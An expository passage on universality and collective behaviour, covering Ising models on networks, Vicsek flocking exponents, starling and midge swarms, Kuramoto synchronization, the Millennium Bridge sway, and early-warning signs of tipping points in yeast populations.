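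Mean-field exponents can fail when a few units have enormous numbers of contacts. Dorogovtsev, Goltsev and Mendes solved the Ising model on random networks in which the share of units with *k* contacts is proportional to 1/*k*^*g* (*Ising Model on Networks with an Arbitrary Distribution of Connections*). If *g* is above 5, the order-parameter exponent is the usual one half. If *g* is between 3 and 5, the exponent is 1/(*g* − 3), which is 1 for *g* = 4 and 2 for *g* = 3.5. Highly connected units almost always follow even a slight majority, so they soon have no more support to add, and the majority grows more gradually beyond the threshold. The susceptibility exponent remains 1. *Ising critical exponents on random trees and graphs* (2012) later studied these exponents rigorously.

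If *g* is 3 or less, the critical temperature, measured as 1/*J*, rises with the size of the population. For *g* = 3 and an average of ten contacts, Dorogovtsev and colleagues' formula gives a critical temperature of about 17 for a thousand units and 35 for a million. If every unit had exactly ten contacts, it would be about 9 for any large population. An experiment on a thousand units would therefore underestimate by about half how much noise a million could withstand. Forecasting is still possible, but it requires knowing the distribution of contacts as well as their average number.

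### Small populations

A finite system has a gradual crossover instead of a sharp transition. The crossover's width and its distance from the infinite system's critical point usually shrink as a power of the system's length, *L*^(−*y*). When every unit interacts with every other, the system has no length, and *The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (2008) shows that the width is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of units. The value of 1/√*n* is 1% for 10,000 units and about 16% for 40.

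With 40 units, the threshold is barely visible. At *K* = 0.5, well below the threshold, chance alone typically produces a split of about 24 to 16, and at the threshold, *K* = 1, the typical split is about 28 to 12. Fitting an exponent requires measurements much closer to the threshold than 16%, but within that range the group's size dominates the result. Irrelevant parameters are also still large, because a cube of 64 units is only four units wide, which allows just two doublings of scale.

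Small populations can also switch from one majority to the other. In an infinite population with *K* = 1.5, the majority of 93% lasts for ever. In a finite population of *n* units, enough units will eventually switch by chance to carry the group past an even split, after which it settles on the opposite majority. If a round is *n* single-unit updates, the average wait is roughly 11 × e^(0.115*n*) rounds, or about 100 rounds for 20 units, 4,000 for 50 and a million for 100. Within one majority, by contrast, *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (2007) shows that the group becomes nearly independent of its starting state in a number of rounds at most proportional to the logarithm of *n*. Over a thousand rounds, 100 units would therefore probably appear to have a stable convention, while 20 units following the same rule would switch several times.

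The loss of sharp exponents matters less in a small group because its behaviour is easier to calculate directly. If 40 identical units all respond to one another, the group's state is just the number of units at +1, which has only 41 possible values. A researcher who knows *K* can calculate the exact probability of each value and how long the group will take to switch on average.

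## Do flocks and swarms fall into universality classes?

A flock is out of equilibrium because its members use energy to move, and their movement keeps changing which of them are neighbours. The criteria used to sort magnets into universality classes therefore do not apply directly. Physicists have had to work out whether flocks have classes of their own, mostly by studying one very simple model.

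### The Vicsek model

In 1995, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, proposed a rule for particles that all move at the same constant speed on a square with joined edges. At each step, every particle does the following:

1. It finds all the particles within a fixed radius, including itself.
2. It takes their average direction, which is the angle whose tangent is the average sine of their directions divided by the average cosine.
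3. It adds a random angle drawn evenly from −η/2 to η/2, where η is the noise.
4. It moves one step in the new direction.

The order parameter is the length of the particles' average velocity divided by their common speed. It is about 0 when they move in random directions and 1 when they all move the same way. The control parameters are the noise and the density, with the radius as the unit of length.

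Vicsek and colleagues simulated between 40 and 10,000 particles. At a density of 0.4, each particle had on average just over one other particle within range, but the group still moved together if the noise was below about 2.9. At that noise level, a particle's direction can differ from the average by up to 83 degrees. The order parameter seemed to fall smoothly to zero at this threshold, with an exponent of 0.45 ± 0.07, so they concluded that the transition was continuous.

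### Why moving units can order in two dimensions

This result was surprising because, if the speed is zero, the particles become a version of the XY model without a grid. In the XY model, fixed magnetic moments can point in any direction in a plane. The Mermin–Wagner theorem rules out long-range order in such a system in two dimensions, at equilibrium and at any temperature above zero.

A rough count shows why. Suppose each fixed unit makes a small random error in direction at every step, and averaging with neighbours spreads the errors by diffusion. After *t* steps, an error has spread over a disc of radius about √*t*, which contains about *t* units. These units have made about *t*² errors in total. Random errors mostly cancel, so their sum is about *t*. The average error per unit therefore does not shrink as the disc grows. Discs of every size add a similar amount, so distant units end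 up pointing in unrelated directions.

Tu and Toner explained how movement changes this in *How birds fly together*, also from 1995. A bird that turns by mistake also drifts sideways and meets new neighbours, so birds that started far apart can influence each other later. Errors therefore spread sideways through the flock faster than by diffusion. In their calculation, an error spreads over a distance proportional to *t*^(5/6) across the direction of travel and *t*^(1/2) along it, reaching about *t*^(4/3) birds. The same count then gives an average error proportional to *t*^(−1/6), which falls to a tenth over a million steps, so the flock stays aligned. Their longer account, *Flocks, herds, and schools*, describes this as negative feedback, because the errors cause the mixing that suppresses them.

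Tu and Toner wrote equations for the density and average velocity of birds at each place, using the terms that the symmetries allow rather than a particular rule for individual birds. The velocity changes as birds carry it with them, relax towards a preferred speed, and even out differences with their neighbours. Pressure, which pushes birds from dense places to sparse ones, and noise also change it. A second equation keeps the total number of birds constant. Physicists call this the Toner–Tu theory.

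### A jump that small simulations hid

In 2004, Grégoire and Chaté found in *Onset of collective and cohesive motion* that the transition is discontinuous. They simulated the Vicsek model on squares up to 1,024 units wide, with up to about 131,000 particles at a density of 1/8. Near the threshold, the flock repeatedly switched between an ordered and a disordered state, and the Binder quantity *U* fell below zero, a sign that two states coexist. They also noted that the exponents reported for the continuous transition were far from satisfying the relation that should link them.

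The ordered particles had gathered into dense bands that travelled through a thin, disordered background. Dense regions order more easily because each particle averages its direction over more neighbours. This effect appears only when the simulation is larger than a band. In *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion*, Chaté, Ginelli and colleagues (2007) estimated that the jump appears on squares about 128 units wide at a density of 2 and a speed of half a unit per step. Such a square holds about 33,000 particles, more than three times the largest group in the 1995 paper.

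The system size needed to see the jump also depends on details that don't affect the final result. About 2,000 particles are enough if each particle misjudges its neighbours' individual directions, rather than averaging them correctly and then steering off that average. If the particles are slow, the jump appears only in larger systems. Chaté and colleagues confirmed it at speeds down to 0.05, but simulating slower particles, including at the original paper's speed of 0.03, would have taken too much computing time.

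Some physicists remained unconvinced that the transition is a jump. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) reports that it still looks continuous with 131,044 particles at a density of 4. This is weak evidence against a jump, because those particles fill a square only 181 units wide, and Chaté and colleagues had found that the width needed to see a jump grows rapidly at high density. *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018) cites work that likens the transition to the one between a liquid and a gas, in which two phases coexist and the outcome depends on the system's history.

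Vicsek and colleagues noticed that their power law held over a wider range in larger systems, and wrote that "only an extremely unusual crossover could change this tendency". There was such a crossover, so the exponent of 0.45 describes groups of a certain size, not a universality class. It can still be useful, because many real groups are smaller than 33,000. But a forecaster who used it for a much larger group would wrongly predict a gradual change instead of a sudden one.

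### The exponents of an ordered flock

Well below the threshold noise, the bands disappear and the flock is roughly uniform. Its fluctuations still follow power laws, at any noise level in this range, because turning the whole flock costs nothing and gentle turns over large regions cost very little. Such a phase can have a universality class of its own, without a critical point. The Toner–Tu theory describes it with three exponents:

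- The roughness exponent gives how differences in direction change with distance. If it is negative, they shrink on larger scales and the flock is ordered.
- The anisotropy exponent compares distances along the direction of travel with distances across it. It is 1 if fluctuations scale in the same way in both directions.
- The dynamic exponent gives how the lifetime of a fluctuation grows with its width.

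Tu and Toner believed that their exponents for two dimensions were exact, but in 2012 Toner found that they had left out some terms. Mahault, Ginelli and Chaté (2019), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Toner and Tu Theory of Polar Flocks*, measured the exponents in Vicsek simulations with a few million to a few billion particles. The flocks were ordered, as predicted, but all three exponents differed from Tu and Toner's values.

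| Two-dimensional flocks | Roughness | Anisotropy | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and Toner, theory | −0.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Mahault and colleagues, simulation | −0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 1.33 ± 0.02 |
| Jentsch and Lee, theory | −0.325 | 0.975 | 1.325 |
| Chaté and Solon, theory | −0.333 | 1 | 1.333 |

Nobody had noticed the discrepancy earlier, partly because a flock's large-scale behaviour appears only beyond about 100 interaction radii, roughly the size of earlier simulations. Many earlier studies had also measured only how much the number of birds in a region fluctuates. When the average number quadruples, this fluctuation doubles if the birds are independent. In a flock, it grows by a factor of 3.0 according to the 1995 theory and 3.2 according to the simulations, and this difference is hard to detect.

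Two explanations of the new values appeared in 2024. Jentsch and Lee (2024), in *A new universality class describes Vicsek's flocking phase in physical dimensions*, applied a renormalization method to simplified Toner–Tu equations that ignore most effects of density. Their numerical calculation broke down below about 2.4 dimensions, so their two-dimensional values rely on a further analytical approximation. In three dimensions, their dynamic exponent is 1.65, compared with about 1.77 in simulations. Chaté and Solon (2024), in *Dynamic Scaling of Two-Dimensional Polar Flocks*, argued from symmetry that the exponents are exactly −1/3, 1 and 4/3. The two sets of predictions for two dimensions differ by less than the simulations' errors, except for the anisotropy exponent, where the simulated value is closer to Jentsch and Lee's.

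Chen, Jentsch, Lee, Toner and two colleagues rejected the claim of exactness in *The inconvenient truth about flocks* (2025). The dispute is partly about whether coarse-graining changes the strength of the noise. Chaté and Solon hold that it does not, because their equation for the flock's direction has the form of a conservation law, in which whatever leaves one region enters another. Chen and colleagues reply that symmetry does not require this form when the number of birds is fixed. They find no exact relation between the three exponents, and conclude that only simulations show that such flocks are ordered in two dimensions.

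Chaté and Solon (2025), in *Comment on "The inconvenient truth about flocks" by Chen et al*, answer that Jentsch and Lee's own calculation had left the noise unchanged. The simulations by Mahault and colleagues also favour an unchanged noise. In two dimensions, an unchanged noise requires the dynamic exponent to equal 1 plus the anisotropy exponent plus twice the roughness exponent, which is 1 + 0.95 − 0.62 = 1.33, the value they measured. But this agreement is approximate and comes from one simulated model, so it cannot prove that the relation is exact.

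There has been more progress on a simpler case, in which birds reproduce and die so quickly that the density stays constant. Chen and colleagues accept two exact relations between the exponents here, and the disagreement is over a third. Chaté and Solon (2026), in *Emergent Symmetry in Constant-Density Flocks*, derive the third relation from a symmetry that the equations lack at small scales but acquire under coarse-graining. Their approximate renormalization flow has six fixed points, not counting mirror images, and only the one with this symmetry is stable. The exponents are then −1/4, 3/4 and 5/4, which also satisfy the other two relations. Patrick Jentsch and Anna Erzberger calculated the same values in August 2026 but regard them as approximate.

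Even if the values are exact, this ordered phase is temporary. Simulations show that defects in the pattern of directions eventually form and destroy it, though this can take a very long time.

### Starlings

The evidence from animals is more limited. In *Scale-free correlations in bird flocks*, Cavagna, Cimarelli and colleagues (2009) reconstructed the positions and velocities of individual starlings in three dimensions. They subtracted the flock's average velocity from each bird's and measured how far the remaining fluctuations were correlated. The correlation length was proportional to the size of the flock, so birds' changes of course were related across the whole group. They suggested that flocks behave like systems at a critical point, where a flock would respond most strongly to a predator.

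Long-range correlations in direction are weak evidence that flocks are near a critical point, because any ordered flock should have them. Correlations in speed are harder to explain, because a change in speed, unlike a collective turn, takes birds away from their preferred speed. *Marginal speed confinement resolves the conflict between correlation and control* (2021) finds that these correlations also grow with the size of the flock. However, starling flocks are highly ordered, whereas a magnet near its critical point is barely ordered. The paper therefore concludes that ordinary closeness to a critical point cannot explain the correlations, and proposes instead that birds control their speed very weakly near the preferred value and more strongly away from it.

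### Midges

Midges provide the closest comparison between a calculated exponent and a measured one. Male midges swarm at dusk over a landmark such as a wet patch of ground. The swarm as a whole stays in place, so it corresponds to the disordered side of the transition. Cavagna, Di Carlo and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Swarms in 3.99 Dimensions*, filmed swarms outdoors with three cameras and measured how long fluctuations in velocity lasted and how far they extended (the correlation length). The lifetime grew as the correlation length to the power 1.37 ± 0.11. Swarms in this series of studies contained 69 to 781 insects.

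Their renormalization calculation gave 1.35 for this dynamic exponent, and simulations of 256 to 2,048 particles gave 1.35 ± 0.04. The calculation has no adjustable parameters. It assumes only that the insects propel themselves and have inertia in turning, so neighbours affect how quickly a midge turns instead of setting its direction immediately.

| Assumption about the units | Calculated dynamic exponent | Lifetime when the correlation length doubles |
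|---|---|---|
| Fixed, without inertia | 2 | 4.0 times longer |
| Moving, without inertia | 1.73 | 3.3 times longer |
| Fixed, with inertia | 1.5 | 2.8 times longer |
| Moving, with inertia | 1.35 | 2.5 times longer |

The measurement clearly rules out the first row and disagrees with the second by more than three times its error. It cannot distinguish 1.35 from 1.5, which is 1.2 times the error away from the measured value. The case for combining movement and inertia therefore rests partly on separate evidence that midges show both.

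The measured value also depends on the method of fitting. An ordinary least-squares fit, which assumes that only the lifetimes contain errors, gives 1.16 ± 0.12. Cavagna and colleagues argue that this is too low because the correlation lengths contain errors too, and their figure of 1.37 comes from a method that treats both quantities alike. Two fits that used estimates of the actual errors gave 1.32 and 1.34, each ± 0.18, which supports their choice. But the match with theory came after the measured value had been revised upward. When *Dynamical renormalization group approach to the collective behaviour of swarms* (2019) calculated 1.5 for fixed units with inertia, the measured value to be explained was about 1.

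The calculation makes two approximations that Cavagna and colleagues call "rather uncontrolled". It assumes that the swarm's density is constant, and it uses an expansion that is accurate just below four dimensions to describe a swarm in three. If the midges' turning loses momentum to the air, the fixed point with exponent 1.35 is unstable, and a large enough swarm would have exponent 1.73 instead. Natural swarms are small enough to stay near the first fixed point, so their class, like the apparent continuity of the Vicsek transition, depends on their size.

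Bonilla and González-Albaladejo (2026), who favour a rival model in which a spring-like force holds the swarm together, list further problems in *Collective animal motion*. The theory predicts a correlation-length exponent of 0.748, but field data give 0.35 ± 0.1. The predicted susceptibility exponent, 1.171, is closer to the field value of 0.9 ± 0.2. All the field exponents, including the dynamic one, combine data from swarms of different species filmed over many years. The field estimates for the correlation length and the susceptibility are also less direct, because they treat the distance between neighbours as the control parameter. The theory also predicts that curves for different swarms should collapse onto one another at all times, but they do so only at short times, a problem that does not depend on the choice of control parameter.

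Laboratory swarms, which have no outside disturbance, have a correlation length of only about three body lengths. Some researchers argue that disturbances restore long correlations. If so, wind or other shared influences might cause part of the correlation in outdoor swarms, much as hidden inputs produced apparent criticality in simulated neurons. Measuring wind and light around natural swarms, or varying disturbances in the laboratory, could test this.

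### What the equations predict

The Toner–Tu equations are better established than any of the exponents. Chen and colleagues start from them, and Chaté and Solon relate them to their own equations for the ordered flock, which they write directly from its symmetries. For flocks of constant density, a standard version of the Toner–Tu equations needs only eight coefficients, however many birds there are. The equations also predict, without a simulation of each bird, that ripples of density travel through a flock at speeds that depend on their angle to its motion. Mahault and colleagues found that these speeds agreed with the simplest version of the theory, which leaves out the terms that cause the dispute. The disputed exponents determine how quickly the ripples fade. The coefficients depend on how the animals interact, so researchers still have to measure them for each kind of animal.

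## Does synchronization follow universal laws?

Fireflies that flash together align their timing, much as birds in a flock align their directions. Physicists usually study this synchronization with a model that Yoshiki Kuramoto introduced in 1975. The model can be solved exactly for an infinite population, and the solution shows which results depend on the details of the units.

### The Kuramoto model

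An oscillator is anything that repeats a cycle, and its phase is an angle giving its position in the cycle. Each oscillator *i* in the model has a natural frequency ω*ᵢ*, the rate at which its phase θ*ᵢ* advances when it is alone. The others pull on it, so that

rate of change of θ*ᵢ* = ω*ᵢ* + (*K*/*N*) × the sum of sin(θ*ⱼ* − θ*ᵢ*) over all *j*,

where *N* is the number of oscillators and *K* is now the coupling strength. If oscillator *j* is slightly ahead, the sine is positive and *i* speeds up. If *j* is slightly behind, *i* slows down.

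To find the order parameter *r*, draw each phase as an arrow of length 1 and average the arrows. The length of the average is *r*. It is near 0 when the phases point in all directions and 1 when they are identical. If ψ is the direction of the average, the equation becomes

rate of change of θ*ᵢ* = ω*ᵢ* − *Kr* sin(θ*ᵢ* − ψ).

Each oscillator therefore responds only to the population average, as each unit does in the mean-field equation. A sine never exceeds 1, so the pull never exceeds *Kr*. Suppose the natural frequencies have a symmetric distribution *g*(ω) with its peak at the centre, and measure them from there. Oscillators within *Kr* of the centre lock to the average. The others keep drifting past it, and their contributions cancel. A locked oscillator settles at an angle from ψ whose sine is ω/*Kr*, so it adds the cosine of that angle to the average. The average must equal the *r*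 that produced it:

*r* = ∫ *g*(ω) √(1 − (ω/*Kr*)²) dω, from −*Kr* to *Kr*.

When *r* is tiny, only oscillators very near the centre lock, and *g*(ω) is almost equal to *g*(0) for all of them. The integral is then *g*(0) × *Kr* × π/2. Dividing both sides by *r* gives the critical coupling,

*K*c = 2/(π*g*(0)).

The more oscillators have frequencies near the centre, the less coupling they need.

A convenient example is the Lorentzian distribution, *g*(ω) = *w*/(π(ω² + *w*²)), where *w* is the half-width, the distance from the centre at which the density falls to half its peak. If *w* is 0.5, *g*(0) is 0.637 and the critical coupling is 1. The integral has an exact value for this distribution, and solving for *r* gives

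*r* = √(1 − *K*c/*K*).

At *K* = 2, *r* is 0.71 and about 78% of the oscillators are locked. Just above the threshold at *K* = 1, *r* is about 0.10 at *K* = 1.01 and 0.20 at *K* = 1.04. It doubles when the distance from the threshold quadruples, so the order-parameter exponent is one half, as in the mean-field equation for magnets.

### What the spread of frequencies changes

The same exponent holds for any smooth, symmetric distribution with a single curved peak. Near the threshold, according to *Explosive transitions in complex networks' structure and dynamics* (2016), *r*² is proportional to (*K* − *K*c) divided by the curvature of the peak. The tails don't affect the exponent, so a Lorentzian gives the same one as a bell curve despite having far more extreme frequencies. A flatter peak does change it. If the density falls away from the centre as ω⁴ instead of ω², the integral gives an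 exponent of one quarter.

With a completely flat distribution, synchronization begins with a jump. If all frequencies between −0.5 and 0.5 are equally common, *r* jumps from 0 to π/4 (about 0.79) as *K* passes its critical value of 2/π (about 0.64). Under a curved peak, oscillators become scarcer away from the centre, so each group that locks causes a smaller group to lock, and the process stops. Under a flat distribution, the process continues until every oscillator has locked because they are equally common throughout the range.

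The behaviour of finite populations depends on still finer details. Near the threshold, the number of oscillators needed to see the behaviour of an infinite population grows as 1/distance from the threshold, raised to a power called the finite-size exponent. This exponent is 2 for an ordinary mean-field magnet. Hong, Chaté and colleagues (2015), in *Finite-size scaling, dynamic fluctuations, and hyperscaling relation in the Kuramoto model*, found 5/2 when they drew the frequencies at random from a bell curve, and about 5/4 when they spaced them regularly to fit the same curve.

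The random case differs because chance decides how many oscillators have frequencies near the centre. About *Nr* oscillators lock, and this number varies by about √(*Nr*) between draws, which shifts the average by √(*r*/*N*). At the threshold, the curvature of the peak limits growth in *r* through a term proportional to *r*³. These terms balance when *r* is proportional to *N*^(−1/5), which corresponds to an exponent of 5/2. This is an effect of quenched disorder, and evenly spaced frequencies remove most of it. In Hong and colleagues' simulations, *r* at the threshold is typically about 0.27 for a thousand randomly drawn oscillators, which an observer could easily mistake for established synchrony, and 0.11 for 100,000.

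Larger simulations did not reproduce the figure of 5/4. Hong and colleagues had used up to 25,600 evenly spaced oscillators. Park and Park (2024), in *Finite-size scaling of the Kuramoto model at criticality*, used up to 262,144 and ran their simulations about 10,000 times longer.

| Population | Finite-size exponent | Oscillators needed when the distance from the threshold halves |
|---|---|---|
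| Random frequencies | 5/2 | 5.7 times as many |
| Ordinary mean-field magnet | 2 | 4 times as many |
| Evenly spaced, Park and Park | 1.54 ± 0.07 | 2.9 times as many |
| Evenly spaced, Hong and colleagues | about 5/4 | 2.4 times as many |

Even the new value depends on small details of the arrangement. When Park and Park moved just two oscillators from the extremes of one nearly even arrangement to its centre, the exponent at the threshold rose from about 1.0 to 1.5. They doubt that this sensitivity would appear in systems with noise, such as real populations. The value for random frequencies is better established, because analytical derivations and simulations agree on it.

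### Explosive synchronization

Networks can preserve these exponents or replace the gradual onset of synchronization with a jump. For networks in which the share of nodes with *k* links is proportional to 1/*k*^*a*, with *a* above 5, *Finite-size scaling of synchronized oscillation on complex networks* (2007) gives the same exponents, 1/2 and 5/2, as for a population in which every oscillator interacts with every other. For grids, where oscillators are coupled only to their neighbours, Tang (2010) reports in *To synchronize or not to synchronize, that is the question* that the whole population synchronizes only above four dimensions. In three and four dimensions, the oscillators form separate synchronized domains.

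The jump appears when better-connected nodes also have higher natural frequencies, a case that *Explosive Synchronization Transitions in Scale-free Networks* (2011) introduced. Suppose a hub with natural frequency 10 is linked to ten outer nodes with natural frequency 1, and each link has strength λ. If all eleven lock, they share the average frequency, 20/11, or 1.82. Each outer node must then speed up by 0.82 through its only link, which can add at most λ. When λ falls below 0.82, all the outer nodes fall out of step with the hub at once, with none dropping out earlier, while *r* is still 0.91.

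Electronic circuits have also shown explosive synchronization. The jump turns back into a gradual transition as the match between frequencies and links weakens. For networks with a full match, a calculation in *Explosive Phenomena in Complex Networks* (2019) gives a jump if *a* is between 2 and 3 and a gradual onset if it is above 3. A forecaster who knew the distributions of frequencies and links, but not which nodes had which frequencies, could therefore predict the wrong kind of transition.

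### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two engineers from Arup, the bridge's designers, reports that up to 2,000 people were on it at once. The bridge swayed sideways so strongly that many held on to the balustrades, and it closed two days later. In later crowd tests, it hardly swayed until the number of walkers reached a critical value, about 160 on the north span.

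Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005), in *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*, explained this with a model close to Kuramoto's. The bridge is a weight on a spring with some damping, which drains energy from its motion. Each walker pushes it from side to side at a rhythm of their own, and the sway in turn speeds up or slows down their steps. Walkers therefore influence one another only through the bridge. The steady states turn out to be the same as in the Kuramoto model, and the critical crowd size is

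4ζ*k*/(π*GCP*).

Here ζ is the damping ratio (0.0075), *k* the bridge's stiffness (4.73 million newtons per metre) and *G* the force of one walker (30 newtons). *C* is a walker's sensitivity to the sway, and *P* is the density of walking rhythms at the bridge's own frequency (0.63), which corresponds to *g*(0). With *C* = 15 the formula gives 159 walkers, but Strogatz and colleagues estimated *C* from the observed number, so this is not an independent prediction. With a slightly refined *C*, the model gives a typical sway of 20 millimetres. This equals the largest sway in the test, but the testers stopped for safety before the sway levelled off.

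Belykh, Jeter and Belykh (2016), in *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge*, point out that the formula makes *P* infinite if all walkers have the same rhythm, which awkwardly implies that even a tiny crowd would set the bridge swaying. They built a model with more realistic foot forces and concluded that walkers had to fall into step for the large sway but perhaps not for its start.

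Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, go further and argue that synchrony is a result of the sway. Allan McRobie, a co-author of the 2005 paper, is among them. Imagine two people who put a foot down at the same moment, one the left and one the right, so that their sideways pushes cancel. If the deck then moves left, one person's leg leans further and pushes harder, while the other's becomes more upright and pushes less. On average the difference acts in the direction of the deck's motion and feeds it. Each walker thus cancels a little of the bridge's damping, and the sway grows once the crowd has cancelled all of it:

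critical crowd size = the bridge's damping / the damping that an average walker cancels.

Belykh and colleagues simulated three kinds of walker on a bridge. Even with walkers who could not change the timing of their steps, the bridge began to sway once the crowd had cancelled its damping. With walkers who synchronized easily, the bridge began to sway before they synchronized.

The threshold of about 160 walkers cannot settle the dispute, and the two models even assume different damping for the same span, 11,000 and 29,251 newton-seconds per metre. Observations from other bridges are more useful, and they favour the later account. Crowds made the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol sway at two frequencies at once, neither of which matched their walking rhythm. Almost 30 bridges have had similar trouble, but direct evidence of synchrony is rare, and the most definitive study estimated that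 20% of the crowd walked in time with the bridge. The later account is weakest on how people balance. In the simulations, walkers who place their feet according to their speed relative to the deck reduce the sway, while those who respond to their speed relative to the ground increase it, and laboratory evidence that people do the second is limited.

The critical crowd size is proportional to the damping under both accounts, so Arup's 37 viscous dampers are the right remedy either way. The accounts differ on bridges that sway slowly, for example at 0.4 cycles per second. People are unlikely to slow their steps enough to match that frequency, so such a bridge would be safe if only synchrony could start the sway. Belykh and colleagues calculate that it would not be safe, and in its own tests Arup found no lower limit to the frequencies at risk.

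### Coupling or a common drive

Strogatz and colleagues proposed testing their assumptions by putting people, one at a time, on a mechanically shaken platform. People tested on separate days could all fall into step with the platform, and so with one another, without any influence between them. A population with a common drive, like the simulated neurons that shared hidden inputs, can look exactly like a coupled one.

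The Kuramoto equation shows how close the resemblance is. Replace the pull of the average, *Kr*, with a fixed pull *F* from an outside rhythm at the central frequency. For the Lorentzian population with *w* = 0.5,

*r* = (√(*F*² + 0.25) − 0.5)/*F*.

With *F* = 1.41, *r* is 0.71, the same as for coupled oscillators at *K* = 2, and the phases have the same distribution. The two systems can be distinguished by intervening on them, but not from a snapshot of their phases.

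| Intervention | Coupled, *K* = 2 | Driven, *F* = 1.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the strength of the pull | *r* falls from 0.71 to 0 | *r* falls from 0.71 to 0.52 |
| Remove half the oscillators at random | *r* falls to 0, if each pair's pull stays the same | *r* stays at 0.71 |
| Isolate one locked oscillator | It returns to its natural frequency | It keeps the outside rhythm |
| Push a tenth of the oscillators to a new phase | The others shift | The others do not react |
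| Restart from random phases | The shared phase differs between runs | The outside rhythm fixes the shared phase |

The driven population also has no threshold, since any drive, however weak, produces some agreement.

Units can also agree because they have a common origin, and language models are a well-measured example. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Each model answered separately, so none of this agreement can come from coupling.

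Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would agree more often than chance. In this sense, the question itself is a common drive. Shared origins also matter. In the second set, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and about 8 points higher for two with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues independently found the same pattern in 2025.

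Agreement can have large collective effects even when agents don't influence each other. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that used language models to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants received no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently, the share would have been 0.75 to the power 20, or 0.3%.

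Once models can see one another's answers, both causes of agreement act at once. To separate them, an experimenter can first record what each model answers alone, then show it randomly chosen answers attributed to the other models and measure how much its own answer changes. Agreement in the first step comes from shared questions and origins, so only the change in the second step measures coupling.

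## Can a tipping point be detected in advance without a model of the system?

If Belykh and colleagues are right about the Millennium Bridge, an engineer could have noticed the danger before the bridge swayed. Walkers cancel the bridge's damping, so a wobble takes longer to die away as the crowd grows. With 120 walkers out of a critical 160, only a quarter of the damping is left and a wobble lasts four times as long as on an empty bridge. The engineer could have measured this by pushing the deck and timing its recovery, without knowing how people walk.

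Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change. Physicists call this critical slowing down. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Anticipating Critical Transitions* (2012), reviewed efforts to use such generic signs as warnings in ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. Researchers hope these signs will work in such different systems because the same mathematics applies to all of them.

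### One equation for every fold

A fold is a point at which a stable state vanishes, and the mean-field equation has one. At *K* = 1.5, a 93% majority for +1 is stable. A push *f* against that majority changes the equation to *m* = tanh(1.5*m* − *f*). As *f* rises to 0.21, the majority shrinks to 79%. Just beyond that value the equation has no positive solution, and the population switches to a 96% majority for −1. Removing the push does not restore the old majority. At a critical point, by contrast, the order parameter changes without a jump.

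A stable state close to a fold always has an unstable state near it. A system on one side of the unstable state returns to the stable one, and a system on the other side moves away for good. Suppose the stable state is the higher of the two, and plot the speed at which the system changes against its present state. The speed is zero at both states, positive between them and negative outside them, so the graph is a hill whose top lies above zero. As the control parameter approaches the fold, the hill sinks and the two states move together, until only the top touches zero. Almost any smooth hill looks like a parabola near its top, whether it describes yeast or an ocean current. In suitable units, therefore,

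rate of change of *x* = *r* − *x*²,

where *r* is the distance of the control parameter from the fold. The stable state is at √*r* and the unstable one at −√*r*. As with universality classes, the details of the system affect only the units and the location of the fold.

### Variance and autocorrelation

If the system is a small distance *y* from the stable state, then *x* = √*r* + *y*, and *y* changes at a rate of about −2√*r* × *y*. A disturbance therefore shrinks to about e^(−*kt*) of its original size in time *t*, where the recovery rate *k* is 2√*r*. This rate falls to zero at the fold.

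Nobody has to disturb the system on purpose, because random noise does so constantly. Noise of strength σ² adds σ² to the variance of *y* in each unit of time, while recovery removes 2*k* times the variance. The two balance when

variance = σ²/(2*k*).

The autocorrelation, which is the correlation between deviations one interval apart, is e^(−*k* × interval). If *k* falls from 1 to 0.2, the variance grows fivefold and the autocorrelation at an interval of 1 rises from 0.37 to 0.82. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used this formula and the one for variance in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*.

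Because *k* depends on the square root of the distance, most of this change comes late.

| Distance to the fold remaining | Recovery rate *k* | Variance, compared with the start | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.4 | 0.49 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 4% | 0.2 | 5 | 0.82 |

Slowing down also makes data less informative, because successive observations resemble each other more. According to Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula, showing with 95% confidence that the variance has risen 1.4-fold takes data spanning about 320 times the original recovery time, 1/*k*. A fivefold rise takes about 70 times the recovery time. For a fish stock with an original recovery time of one year, detecting even the fivefold rise would take about 70 years of records.

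### Yeast and a lake

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, tested the theory on yeast populations whose fold they had located. Yeast breaks down sucrose outside the cell, so each cell feeds partly on sugar that others release, and sparse populations grow slowly. Every day they moved a small part of each culture, for example 1 part in 750, into fresh medium. This dilution acts like a death rate. At dilution factors between about 500 and 1,600, dense cultures survived and sparse ones died out. Above that range, every culture collapsed.

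They then followed at least 46 replicate cultures at each setting for five days. As the fold approached, the standard deviation of the density more than doubled, and the autocorrelation time, which corresponds to 1/*k*, rose from less than two days to more than a week. These changes are consistent, since a 3.5-fold rise in 1/*k* should raise the standard deviation about 1.9-fold. After a day in salty medium, cultures at low dilution recovered and those at higher dilution went extinct, which confirmed that cultures closer to the fold were more fragile. Skewness, which measures how lopsided the fluctuations are, showed no systematic change, although other researchers had proposed it as a warning sign.

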